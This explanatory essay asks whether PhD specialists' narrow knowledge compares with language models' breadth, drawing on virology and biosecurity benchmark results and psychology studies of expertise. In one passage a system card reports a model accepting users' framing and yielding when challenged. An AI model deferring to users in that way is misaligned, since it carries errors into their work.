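# Narrow specialist knowledge of PhDs compared with the breadth of language models

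## Specialties, expert baselines and how people and models are compared

Universities award a doctorate, or PhD, for original research on a narrow question. Someone who earns one in psychology may have spent five years studying how people forget lists of words. The degree certifies a command of that problem and the literature around it, not of psychology as a whole. In discussions of artificial intelligence, however, people use the degree as a standard for whole disciplines. Developers and journalists describe a language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce new text) as "PhD-level" in chemistry, or simply as "PhD-level" without naming a field.

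The broadest version of the comparison came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman called it a PhD-level expert "in anything, any area you need", as Smith (2025) reported for *Fortune*. That description combines the depth of one person's expertise with a breadth that no person has. By November 2026, Altman was comparing AI with leading scientists instead of PhD graduates. The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had started the year mostly less smart than the smartest scientist and was now mostly smarter.

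One possible explanation is that experts answer well only within a narrow part of their discipline, while language models answer about equally well everywhere. A model could then beat almost any expert on almost any question and still lose to a specialist on a question in that person's specialty. But experts may carry more of their skill across a discipline than this explanation assumes, models may have gaps of their own, and answering questions may be a poor measure of what a doctorate teaches.

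Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, leans towards the last of these in Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025). Because anyone can look facts up, Fortnow defines PhD-level intelligence as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Fortnow added that the word "field" has narrowed as knowledge has become more specialised, but put the problem aside because OpenAI was claiming every field. Fortnow then tested GPT-5 on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes through a network. One paper shows that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it is not. Fortnow questioned GPT-5 much as examiners question a doctoral candidate and judged that it would probably have passed. This is a fair test of depth on one topic, but it reveals little about breadth. Fortnow also wrote that models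 had mostly not produced original research, a claim that has dated quickly. Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* (2026) cites a public ledger with dozens of open mathematical problems that AI has fully resolved.

### Why researchers specialise

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones attributes narrow specialization to the accumulation of knowledge. Newcomers must learn a fair part of what earlier generations found before they can add to it. The stock of knowledge grows while human lifespans and the capacity to learn stay about the same, so each generation has more to learn. People respond by studying for longer and by mastering a smaller part of the subject. Both responses reduce what one person can achieve alone, so researchers rely more on teams. Jones argues that economic growth suffers as well.

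Einstein made the same complaint in 1932, before economists studied the problem. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, quoted his argument that knowledge had deepened in every field of science but people's capacity to absorb it had not grown, so each investigator would inevitably retreat into a smaller and smaller area.

If Jones is right, people should do their first important work later than they used to. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors do produce their major achievements at older ages than their counterparts did a century ago. The change comes from a large drop in productivity in the early years, which a longer productive spell after middle age does not make up for. The early drop also follows the age at which people finish a PhD, as one would expect if training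 causes the delay. It is less clear that training has lengthened because there is more to learn. Universities can lengthen a degree for other reasons, and age data alone would look much the same.

The other evidence people usually cite for the burden of knowledge is that research teams have grown over a long period. Fourie credits Jones and two co-authors with documenting this growth in 2007. Teams could grow because narrow specialists need one another's knowledge, but also because large laboratories need more workers. In Fourie's own model, the team leader supplies judgment and the other members run experiments, write code and collect data. Nobody joins to fill a gap in someone else's knowledge. Growing teams are therefore consistent with the burden of knowledge but aren't strong evidence for it.

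Researchers who change topic provide better evidence. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Hill, Yin, Jones and colleagues measured how far each of millions of papers and patents lay from its creators' earlier work. Impact dropped steeply with distance, a pattern they named the "pivot penalty". In the San Francisco talk, Jones added that the drop became steeper from the 1970s to the 1990s and again to the 2010s, as one would expect if the burden were growing. But impact is not a direct measure of knowledge, because a researcher who changes topic may understand the new one perfectly well and lack the collaborators, equipment or reputation to have much impact there. The pivot penalty shows that the effects of expertise are local, but it doesn't measure how many questions a specialist could answer about a neighbouring topic.

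### Why a language model does not have to choose a field

Jones pictures research as a long hallway of closed doors, where each researcher knows one stretch and tries the doors nearby. An economist cannot suddenly walk down to the rocket science end. A language model, by contrast, is trained on the writing of all fields together. It predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a prediction closer to the real text more likely. Jones's argument centres on the limited number of years one person has for learning. That limit does not apply to a model in the same form, because many processors share the work and time spent on virology papers does not come out of a single career that is also needed for tax law.

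Language models have other limits. Training costs money, a model has a finite size, and it can learn from text only what somebody wrote down. A bench technique that technicians show one another in person may hardly appear in print. Even a model that had read everything might not know every subject equally well. In the tests of *Xpertbench* (2026), for instance, one leading model did best in education and another in science and engineering.

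Jones also argues that broad knowledge helps in finding new combinations of ideas, but that a research project involves many other tasks, and when these depend on one another, the slowest can hold up the rest. If the breadth of models were already replacing colleagues from other specialties, team sizes might have begun to change. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper up to December 2025. This is weak evidence either way, because researchers only began using AI coding agents in large numbers around the end of that year.

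### In-field, near-field and out-of-field questions

Comparing people with models requires knowing how far each question is from the specialty of the person answering it. The useful unit is the subspecialty, the part of a discipline in which someone does research or practises. For a psychologist whose subspecialty is memory, a question about memory is in-field. A question about how people form impressions of strangers is near-field, because it belongs to social psychology, a neighbouring subspecialty in the same discipline. A question about organic chemistry is out-of-field, because it belongs to a different discipline.

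The borders between subspecialties are rough. Two memory researchers, one working on infants and the other on brain scans, may have less expertise in common than their label suggests. Anyone who defines subspecialties broadly will count some near-field questions as in-field.

An expert baseline is the score that human experts reach on the same questions as a model. Its meaning depends on which experts took the test, and recent studies have chosen them in quite different ways. *SciPredict* (2026) tests predictions of the outcomes of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers matched each participant's expertise to the subdomain of the task so that they could measure expert reasoning without what they call "domain mismatch". About three quarters of the participants held doctorates.

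*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, used an even more demanding human baseline. The 24 human participants had research experience directly related to their tasks. Before starting, each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and to write a short literature review. At least two people attempted every task, and only the best attempt counted as the baseline. This is about as demanding as a human baseline can be, and it represents a well-prepared specialist performing well.

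*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test, defined its experts more loosely. Its recruiters accepted biologists with a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology "or a similar field", and people with equivalent experience in industry. All needed at least a year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years of programming in Python. The baseline is the mean for the whole group, which probably mixes people from the field with people from nearby fields, and nobody can separate the two using that mean.

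Tests that admit only experts whose specialty closely matches the questions, or that average close and less close matches together, are fine for finding out whether a model can match a suitable human. But they don't show how quickly expertise declines outside a person's specialty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, partly addresses this with a guideline that developers state the specific domain of the experts in a baseline. Without that detail, a claim that a model beat "experts" is hard to interpret.

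### GPQA and the two ends of the scale

The best-known test with a second human group is GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, which David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctoral-level training in the discipline scored 65%, and people with comparable training in other disciplines scored 34%, according to a summary quoted by From the New World. The second group had unrestricted access to the web, as Steel.dev notes, and spent an average of over 35 minutes per question, as Rein reported on an NYU blog. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so this group scored nine points above chance.

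Model scores from 2023 are out of date. By September 2026, the top model had reached 95.45% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores no longer distinguish them (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). That figure is not directly comparable with the human score of 65%, which Rein's team computed on all the questions they had collected. They chose the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly and most people outside the field had not.

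The 31-point gap between GPQA's two human scores, 34% and 65%, remains useful, though the higher score does not come purely from people working in their own field. Experts answered each other's questions within a domain, and Rein remarks that even two experts in the same subdomain can know different things. The 65% may well include some answers from chemists working outside their subspecialty. GPQA does not report a separate score for those chemists, so it is unclear where between 34% and 65% a specialist from a neighbouring subspecialty would score.

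### The share of advantage lost

A simple ratio puts a number on that missing position:

Share of advantage lost = (in-field score − near-field score) ÷ (in-field score − out-of-field score)

The denominator is a specialist's whole advantage over an outsider, and the numerator is the part of that advantage lost in a neighbouring subspecialty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that specialists score 65% on questions from their own subspecialty, 45% on questions from a neighbouring one and 35% on questions from another discipline. The whole advantage is 65 − 35 = 30 points and the loss in the neighbouring subspecialty is 65 − 45 = 20 points, so specialists lose 20 ÷ 30, or about two thirds, of their advantage while still within their discipline. A share of 0 would mean that a neighbour does as well as a specialist, and a share of 1 that a neighbour does no better than an outsider.

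The usual correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests leaves the ratio at 0.67. It subtracts the guessing rate from each score and rescales the remainder, which affects the top and bottom of the fraction equally. However, the ratio is unreliable when specialists barely outscore outsiders. If their total advantage is three points, one or two lucky answers could move the ratio from near 0 to near 1. The questions must also be similarly difficult at all three distances, or a hard set of near-field questions will look like a loss of expertise.

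### Two claims that are easy to run together

People who call experts narrow may mean that they do badly just outside their specialty. They may also mean that experts score low even inside it. The share of advantage lost bears only on the fall outside the specialty, as three invented groups of experts show:

| Group | In-field | Near-field | Out-of-field | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
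| High score at home, steep fall | 65% | 45% | 35% | 0.67 |
| Low score at home, steep fall | 35% | 15% | 5% | 0.67 |
| Low score at home, gentle fall | 35% | 33% | 5% | 0.07 |

The claims also need different evidence. To show that scores fall steeply outside a specialty, a study has to test specialists on both in-field and near-field questions, which few studies do. In-field questions alone can show a low score inside the specialty, but the result then depends on the answer key, the answers that the test makers count as correct. If the key is wrong or the questions are obscure, a competent specialist will look ignorant.

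Experts' scores within their subspecialty and the drop in their scores outside it matter for different reasons. If experts do very well within their subspecialty but much worse outside it, a model that only equals the specialist in each subspecialty will outscore any single person across a discipline, but someone with a hard question can still get an equally good answer from the right specialist. If specialists miss most of the questions in their own area, as virologists did on a test of practical laboratory knowledge with questions matched to each one's stated expertise, a model can outperform them even there, provided that the answer key is sound.

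## The virology test and three readings of its result

The virologists who missed most of the questions in their own area were taking the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the test in April 2025. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist on the team that built the test explains why they built it and how they interpret the result.

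The test's makers wanted to know how much practical help a language model could give someone working with viruses. Virology is dual-use because the skills that produce vaccines can also help someone cause an outbreak. Factual exam questions would have been a poor measure of that help. Much laboratory work consists of working out why an experiment failed, and researchers learn to do that more from colleagues than from textbooks. SecureBio calls this tacit knowledge, which researchers use and pass on in conversation but seldom write down.

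### How the test works

The team recruited virologists who had done at least a year of graduate-level research, some by email and others in person at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting. They averaged just under six years of such research. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each question presents a practical problem, often with an image, and the person or model taking the test has to say what went wrong or what to do next.

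Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind. The team also threw out the questions that people without expertise in virology could answer using web searches. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 in text only.

The virology test covers less than its name suggests. The team concentrated on methods with dual-use potential and closely related ones. It left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

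For the expert baseline, virologists declared which methods they were best at, and each then answered questions chosen to fit those areas. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that nobody received a question they had helped to write or review. The virologists could also use the internet. Their questions matched their expertise much more closely than in GPQA, where a chemist might get a question from anywhere in chemistry.

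### The results in 2025 and 2026

The virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. However, o3 answered the whole test, while each virologist answered only part of it. To make the comparison fairer, SecureBio scored each model against each virologist on only the questions that person had answered. On this measure, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

The lead goes back to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024 and was the first model to beat the median virologist. That was months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to the Center for AI Safety, all but one of the frontier models in the study beat the expert average. Anthropic reported that its own models went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

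Scores have continued to rise. In SecureBio's April 2026 test, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model, again above every expert. In September 2026 Anthropic published scores between 55% and 59% for three Claude models in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports the highest score.

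| Model | Score | Virologists outscored on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not given | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o1 | not given | 89% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | not given |
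| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | not given |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | not given |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | not given |

Small differences in the lower half of the table mean little. Anthropic's recent update to its version of the test was enough to reverse the order of two models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version and trailed it by 55% to 59% on the new one. xAI gives no expert baseline or details of its marking, so Grok's lead may come partly from the way xAI ran the test. The two accounts from 2025 also differ slightly, as AI Frontiers reports that 57 virologists helped develop the test and that o3 outscored 95% of the experts. These problems don't affect the comparison with people, because every 2026 score in the table is more than twice the virologists' average.

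The virologists averaged 22.1%, but their scores varied widely. About a quarter of them did at least as well on their own questions as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6% overall. Some specialists were evidently far better than average, and no model outscored all of them until 2026.

### What the result leaves open about neighbouring fields

SecureBio reports virologists' scores only on questions in what they described as their own fields, so the results cannot show how quickly a specialist's knowledge declines outside the subspecialty. A virologist who scores 22% on familiar methods might score 20% or 5% on a neighbouring laboratory's methods. The result is therefore not evidence that experts cannot answer questions just outside their own area, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

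Even with a near-field score, we couldn't work out what share of their advantage specialists lose in a neighbouring field. That calculation also needs a fair score for outsiders, and the test's makers removed the questions that outsiders could answer. The outsiders' score on the remaining questions is therefore artificially low, which inflates the specialists' whole advantage and makes any loss in a neighbouring field look smaller by comparison.

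SecureBio has since written companion tests, and its *2025 in Review* lists non-public ones on molecular biology, human pathogens and very rare biological knowledge. If the same virologists took both the virology and molecular biology tests, the results would begin to show how much skill carries over. SecureBio's published material on the tests compares models with the experts on each test separately.

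On the virology test, specialists scored low in their own field, and models scored much higher. This result has at least three possible explanations, with quite different consequences for anyone deciding whether to consult a specialist or a model.

### Pooled knowledge and the wisdom of the crowd

SecureBio itself takes the scores largely at face value. A few virologists had agreed on the right answer to each question, so test-takers were in effect trying to find the experts' consensus. Individual virologists were worse at this than SecureBio had expected, and the leading models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio concludes that the models' training text contains a strong record of what experts agree on. It describes the result as "the wisdom of the crowd", the finding that the combined judgement of many people is often better than most of their individual judgements.

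The virologist who wrote the account recognised this from doctoral work. When an experiment failed, researchers usually consulted several colleagues, each of whom had spent between two and twenty years on variations of one technique. They showed these colleagues their images and notes and explained what they planned to try next. Nobody expected a single colleague to have all the answers. In SecureBio's view, consulting a language model is equivalent to having hundreds of these conversations, because the model has absorbed fragments of advice from papers, online forums and patents.

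If this is right, and practical knowledge is spread thinly across a field, even among people who work on the same methods, then 22.1% is roughly what one would expect from competent specialists. This goes further than Jones's burden of knowledge, because it implies that even a narrowed field has more practical problems than one researcher will meet in a career, and that researchers have always filled the gaps by asking others.

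The phrase "wisdom of the crowd" covers two mechanisms. With averaging, individual experts make different mistakes, the mistakes cancel out, and a model learns the answer most writers converge on. With coverage, someone has met the problem and written down the solution, and the model has trained on it. A model that works by averaging should do badly on topics that only a few people know about, because there are too few answers to average.

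SecureBio's test of rare knowledge, World Class Bio, helps to separate these readings. It has 96 questions about things that only a handful of specialists worldwide are supposed to know, and test-takers answer in their own words. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, more than any human expert who took the test. Averaging can hardly explain that score. Coverage might, if those specialists published what they know, but the model may also have worked out some answers from general principles, in which case "pooled knowledge" would be the wrong description of what it was doing.

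Stored knowledge seems to account for much of the models' performance on the virology test. Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored the median virologist before developers had released models that reason at length, so long reasoning was not necessary to reach that level. It may have contributed more to the later rise in scores from 44% to over 60%.

It is still odd that models learn tacit knowledge from text. If the answers were on the web, the non-experts using search engines should have found more of them. SecureBio replies that the knowledge was there in scattered pieces that no individual had put together. This is plausible, since someone who doesn't know the subject doesn't know what to search for. But this is SecureBio's interpretation of the scores, and it has not shown which texts a model drew on for a given answer.

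### A score that the test itself produces

A sceptic can accept every number in the table and still deny that virologists know little. The sceptic would argue that the 22.1% score resulted more from the test's design than from gaps in virologists' knowledge, because its makers chose questions and an answer key that would have given almost any specialist a low score. No prominent critic of the test seems to argue for this explanation. SecureBio doesn't hold it either, but has been open about the facts that support it.

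The answer key consists of answers that a few virologists agreed on. Laboratory problems often have more than one workable solution, but a virologist whose preferred remedy differs from the panel's gets no credit. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to ask how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". If a model can be right when the key is wrong, a virologist's correct answer could also be marked wrong.

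The choice of questions also matters. Many came from what AI Frontiers describes as niche problems in the contributors' own experiments. A virologist may have used a method successfully for years without meeting the particular failure that another laboratory met. The test's makers also left out the general methods that most virologists share and discarded questions whose answers non-experts could find on the web, which presumably included many that any virologist would have answered easily. Strict marking could lower the score further, as could a loose match between a virologist's declared area of expertise and the questions chosen for it.

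An expert average depends heavily on the questions. AI Frontiers reports that on three other biology tests, experts averaged 38% (BioLP-bench), 60% (a test of knowledge relevant to weapons) and 79% (ProtocolQA), all well above the virologists' 22%. BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA both concern mistakes in laboratory protocols, yet experts scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA. Different people took each test, which may explain part of the spread. Still, the 22% is not a direct measure of how much virologists know.

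The difficulty of the questions explains why the virologists scored low, but not why the models scored higher. In the extreme case, the 180 or so discarded questions would all have been sound and easy, and both virologists and models would have answered every one correctly. Putting them back would then raise the virologists' average from 22% to about 50% and o3's score from 44% to about 64%, which narrows the gap but leaves o3 ahead. Many errors in the answer key would lower the models' scores too.

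To explain the ranking, the sceptic needs a feature of the test that favours models in particular, and the consensus answer key might be one. A program that has learned to predict what people write may be good at guessing what a panel of virologists would say, while a virologist at the bench may rely on what worked last time. The models would then be better at agreeing with experts without being better at fixing a failed experiment. SecureBio's wording, about finding the expert consensus, is compatible with this explanation. Only laboratory results can distinguish the two skills, and in 2025 SecureBio expected follow-up studies to examine whether help from AI improves those results.

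One piece of evidence counts against the sceptic. After the test, the makers asked some of the participants whether a model that merely matched their own performance on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all of them expected large gains. People who had just sat through a set of contrived or trivial puzzles would hardly have said so. (None of them was using a language model at work at the time, so they were guessing about the gains, but they were well placed to judge whether the problems were realistic.)

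Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reported that models had largely saturated two of three common biology tests, meaning that their scores had bunched near the maximum. The virology test was the exception and still is, with a best score of 67%. This can support either side, since the remaining questions may be hard, or the answer key may include some answers that a well-informed model or person would reject.

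### Judgement that the questions do not measure

Other people accept that models answer the questions better but doubt that this amounts to expertise. Fortnow, for example, thinks that anyone can look facts up and that a doctorate teaches something else. Several organisations that test models closely, and have seen them beat virologists on this test, have also reached conclusions of this kind.

Anthropic gives the most detailed reading. In its September 2026 system card, it reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test but argues that the model cannot stand in for a scarce specialist. It cites weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misplaced precision and mistakes that take considerable expertise to notice. The model tended to accept the user's framing, so weak questions got weak answers. It also presented optimistic plans and readily gave way when challenged on them. Users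 who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who did not carried them into their work.

The ratings from Anthropic's expert panel contrast with the test score. Panel members worked with the model on demanding scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in adjacent domains. By that rating, a model with more than twice the average virologist's test score was less helpful in use than a knowledgeable specialist. The panel was small, its task differed from the test, and most of its members used an earlier version of the model. But the result is what one would expect if a specialist's value lies largely in something other than giving answers. The definition of a 2 also includes help in adjacent domains,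 which is where a narrow expert would need it most.

A second exercise at Anthropic looked at whether specialists still have an advantage when everyone has the model. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included a plant pathology specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, but graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' advantage came from spotting fine technical points, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that was missing from the model's output.

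This marginal lead only weakly supports the case for specialists. If knowledge of the subspecialty were decisive, three generalists should not have come so close, and Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame the gap. With only five teams, the lead could also be luck. The result still supports the modest claim that a specialist can notice some things that the model and a well-equipped generalist both miss.

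Anthropic is not a disinterested judge, because its own safety policy would put a model above a risk threshold if the company found that the model could replace scarce experts. But outside assessors reach a similar view. Scientists at SecureBio, which has no model to sell, found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic decides such matters largely by feel and disputes one of its other risk findings, but he agrees with this one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the next model, Mythos 5.2, showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers of only shallow relevance and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A team of experts in the subject wrote the highest-rated report in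 that exercise, and most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model.

Some of the evidence points the other way. When three experienced biologists at SecureBio questioned GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours, they found its research questions creative and its experimental plans similar to real postdoctoral projects. In one case its proposals largely matched a follow-up study the researchers had done but not yet published. Models also do well on some tasks with no published answer to recall. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of unpublished RNA sequences with measurements and asked it to predict the scores of others. It did better than 90% of the 57 skilled people who had tried the same task. Judgement is harder to measure than knowledge, and critics may use the word for whatever models cannot yet do. Anthropic once wrote that models could not do science autonomously at an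 expert level, but AI has since solved open mathematical problems, which makes such a general claim hard to defend.

The same camp also complains that the breadth of models is patchier than a comparison in one field suggests. Of three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a score of 0. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on the virology test and on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory skills (80.7%, up from 71.1%), but worse on open-ended questions about mistakes in protocols (79.6%, down from 87.0%). These skills are closely related, and a model that just knew more biology should have improved at all of them. But GPT-5.5 beat every expert on SecureBio's tests of virology, molecular biology and human pathogens, so a model may lead people across a whole discipline even if its knowledge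 is uneven.

### Where the explanations part

The three explanations can all be partly true. Specialists may know less than people assume, score lower than they deserve because the test is quirky, and still have judgement that no test question measures. The answers to five questions would largely settle how much each explanation contributes to the result.

1. How far do experts fall outside their own specialty? The virology test contains no near-field scores, and the case for using a broad model instead of a specialist depends heavily on them. If practical knowledge is as scattered as SecureBio thinks, a virologist may have only a little more of it at home than next door.
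2. What does a low score inside a specialty measure? SecureBio takes it as a sign of how little one person can know. A sceptic takes it as a sign of obscure questions and a key that leaves out good answers.
3. Should a model compete with one specialist or with several who can confer? If models have absorbed what a whole field knows, a group of virologists ought to recover much of the ground that each of them loses alone. If the key is at fault, conferring will help less.
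4. Do models know all fields about equally well? A lead in virology says nothing about subjects in which people have written less down, and a model with large gaps would still need a specialist to cover them.
5. Does broad knowledge carry over to specialist work? Anthropic's generalists came close to the specialists with a model's help, while its reviewers kept finding mistakes that only a specialist would catch. How often such mistakes ruin a project will decide how much a high test score is worth.

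## How far experts fall outside their own specialty

Schunn and Anderson's *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* describes an early study, published by Voss, Tyler and Yengo in 1983, that gave experts a problem close to their own field. Participants had to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity, and explain how they would raise it. Some were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, and others were political scientists who worked on other regions, such as Latin America. The study also included chemists from a university faculty and undergraduates on a course in Soviet domestic policy.

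Like the Soviet specialists, the political scientists who specialized in other regions spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and students went quickly to a long list of concrete ones. But when participants had to support their solutions, only the Soviet specialists gave long chains of argument. The other political scientists, including those who specialized in Latin America, gave short ones and did no better on this measure than the chemists.

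Nobody could check these answers against a correct one, and a longer argument isn't necessarily a better one. The chemists' results are also hard to interpret because, as Schunn and Anderson point out, the chemists may have had the same analytical skills but known too little about the subject to use them. Still, the experts' approach to a problem carried over to a neighbouring subspecialty while their ability to argue for a particular answer did not, and a single score would have hidden that difference.

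### Designing a taste test

*How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (Schraagen, 1990) used a similar design with a problem from sensory psychology, the study of how people see, hear, smell and taste. In the problem, the makers of Coca-Cola have received complaints about its taste and want to know exactly what people taste when they drink it, compared with Pepsi and a house brand. Participants were recorded as they planned a study aloud. Nine were undergraduates who had designed one or two experiments, and three were graduate students with slightly more experience. The other seven had at least ten years' experience of designing experiments, four of them in sensory psychology and three in other areas.

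| Average per person | Undergraduates | Graduate students | Experienced, other areas | Sensory specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions proposed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Minutes spent | 5 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Remarks analysing the problem before planning | 2.2 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| Uses of mental simulation | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The experienced researchers from other areas took the same steps as the sensory specialists, in much the same order. They made sense of the problem, chose a type of experiment, filled in its details and checked it for flaws. The undergraduates moved between these steps almost at random.

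The researchers from other areas made up for what they didn't know by using mental simulation, running through the experiment in their heads until something went wrong. One of them imagined giving a taster a second drink and realized that the first might affect its taste. The taster might need a bite of bread, a minute's wait or a neutral drink in between, but this researcher didn't know which. The sensory specialists seldom needed mental simulation because they already knew the standard procedures. One of them said at once that market research could never show what people taste, and recommended a descriptive panel instead.

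By number of solutions, the researchers from other areas lost a little over a third of the specialists' advantage over undergraduates ((4.2 − 3.0) ÷ (4.2 − 1.0)). But the number of solutions matters less than whether they would work. In *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, Schraagen (1993) reports that experts new to the area produced solutions of considerably lower quality. He concludes that the form of their reasoning stayed intact while its content suffered. According to Schunn and Anderson, these experts' designs were perfectly logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons.

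Other sensory specialists judged quality, and they may have preferred the methods they use themselves. The study also included only three experienced researchers from other areas, and Schraagen alone coded what each participant said. It is better evidence of how experts reason in a neighbouring subspecialty than of how much worse their answers are.

### Memory researchers and other psychologists

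In both the farming and cola problems, participants had to produce a practical plan and couldn't see any results and try again. Schunn and Anderson wanted a task closer to ordinary research. In their 1999 study, participants investigated the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions. Memory researchers did not yet know what caused it.

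Four of the participants were cognitive psychologists who had done much of their research on memory. Another six were social and developmental psychologists at a similar stage in their careers. The memory researchers averaged 17.5 years since the PhD and 41 journal articles, compared with 13 years and 36 articles for the other psychologists, differences small enough to be due to chance. The memory researchers averaged 20 publications on memory, while the others averaged 1.5. Thirty Carnegie Mellon University undergraduates, in subjects ranging from engineering to the arts, also took part.

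Everyone had to judge two theories of the spacing effect. According to the shifting-context theory, people associate what they learn with their surroundings and mood at the time. These change gradually, so spaced sessions create more varied associations, and at least one is more likely to match the situation at the test. According to the frequency-regularity theory, the mind uses the gaps between past encounters with something to estimate how long it will be needed, and more slowly forgets things it has encountered at long intervals.

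Participants tested these theories in a computer-simulated laboratory. They could vary how often imaginary subjects studied a list of words, the time between sessions, the delay before the test, the type of test, and whether the surroundings or mood changed between sessions or at the test. The program calculated the results from a mathematical model of memory in which changing the context between study sessions made no difference, so well-chosen experiments would count against the shifting-context theory. All four memory researchers rejected the theory, but a much smaller proportion of the other participants did.

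Schunn and Anderson then looked at the skills behind this result. A domain-specific skill works only in one research area, while a domain-general skill works across areas. To tell them apart, they wrote each skill as an if-then rule and asked whether the rule relied on facts about memory, so they did not label a skill "general" just because both groups of psychologists had it.

Three of the skills were domain-specific. One was knowing to vary the type of memory test, because results often depend on it. Another was choosing study gaps and test delays of similar length, because the frequency-regularity theory makes important predictions for those cases. The third was avoiding settings so easy or so hard that everyone would score near the top or bottom. The ten domain-general skills included designing experiments around the theories, basing conclusions on evidence, ignoring random noise, and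 recognising an interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on another.

On the domain-specific skills taken together, the memory researchers did far better than everyone else, and the other psychologists did no better than the undergraduates. On the domain-general skills, the two groups of psychologists did equally well, and both did far better than the undergraduates. The first row of the table shows a domain-specific measure, and the other four show domain-general ones. The table splits the undergraduates by their mathematics score on the SAT, a US college admissions test.

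| Measure | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Undergraduates, higher SAT | Undergraduates, lower SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran an experiment with all scores near the top or bottom | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Mentioned a theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Chose poor values for a variable (average rate) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged a theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
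| Drew correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |

Psychologists from other areas therefore lost nearly all of the specialists' advantage over undergraduates on domain-specific skills and almost none of it on domain-general ones. The undergraduates stand in here for experts from another discipline. This probably makes little difference for domain-specific skills, because a chemist would know no more about memory tests than a student does. It matters more for general skills, because a chemist might also design sensible experiments and interpret interactions correctly. Memory researchers would then have no advantage in these skills to lose, and the share lost would be meaningless.

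With groups this small, averages can hide large differences between individual measures. The 17% in the first row, for example, is one person out of six. Drawing correct conclusions about single variables counts as a general skill, yet the other psychologists scored 12 points below the memory researchers and only about 7 above the undergraduates as a whole, which gives a share of about 0.6. None of the differences on this measure is statistically significant, so they deserve little weight.

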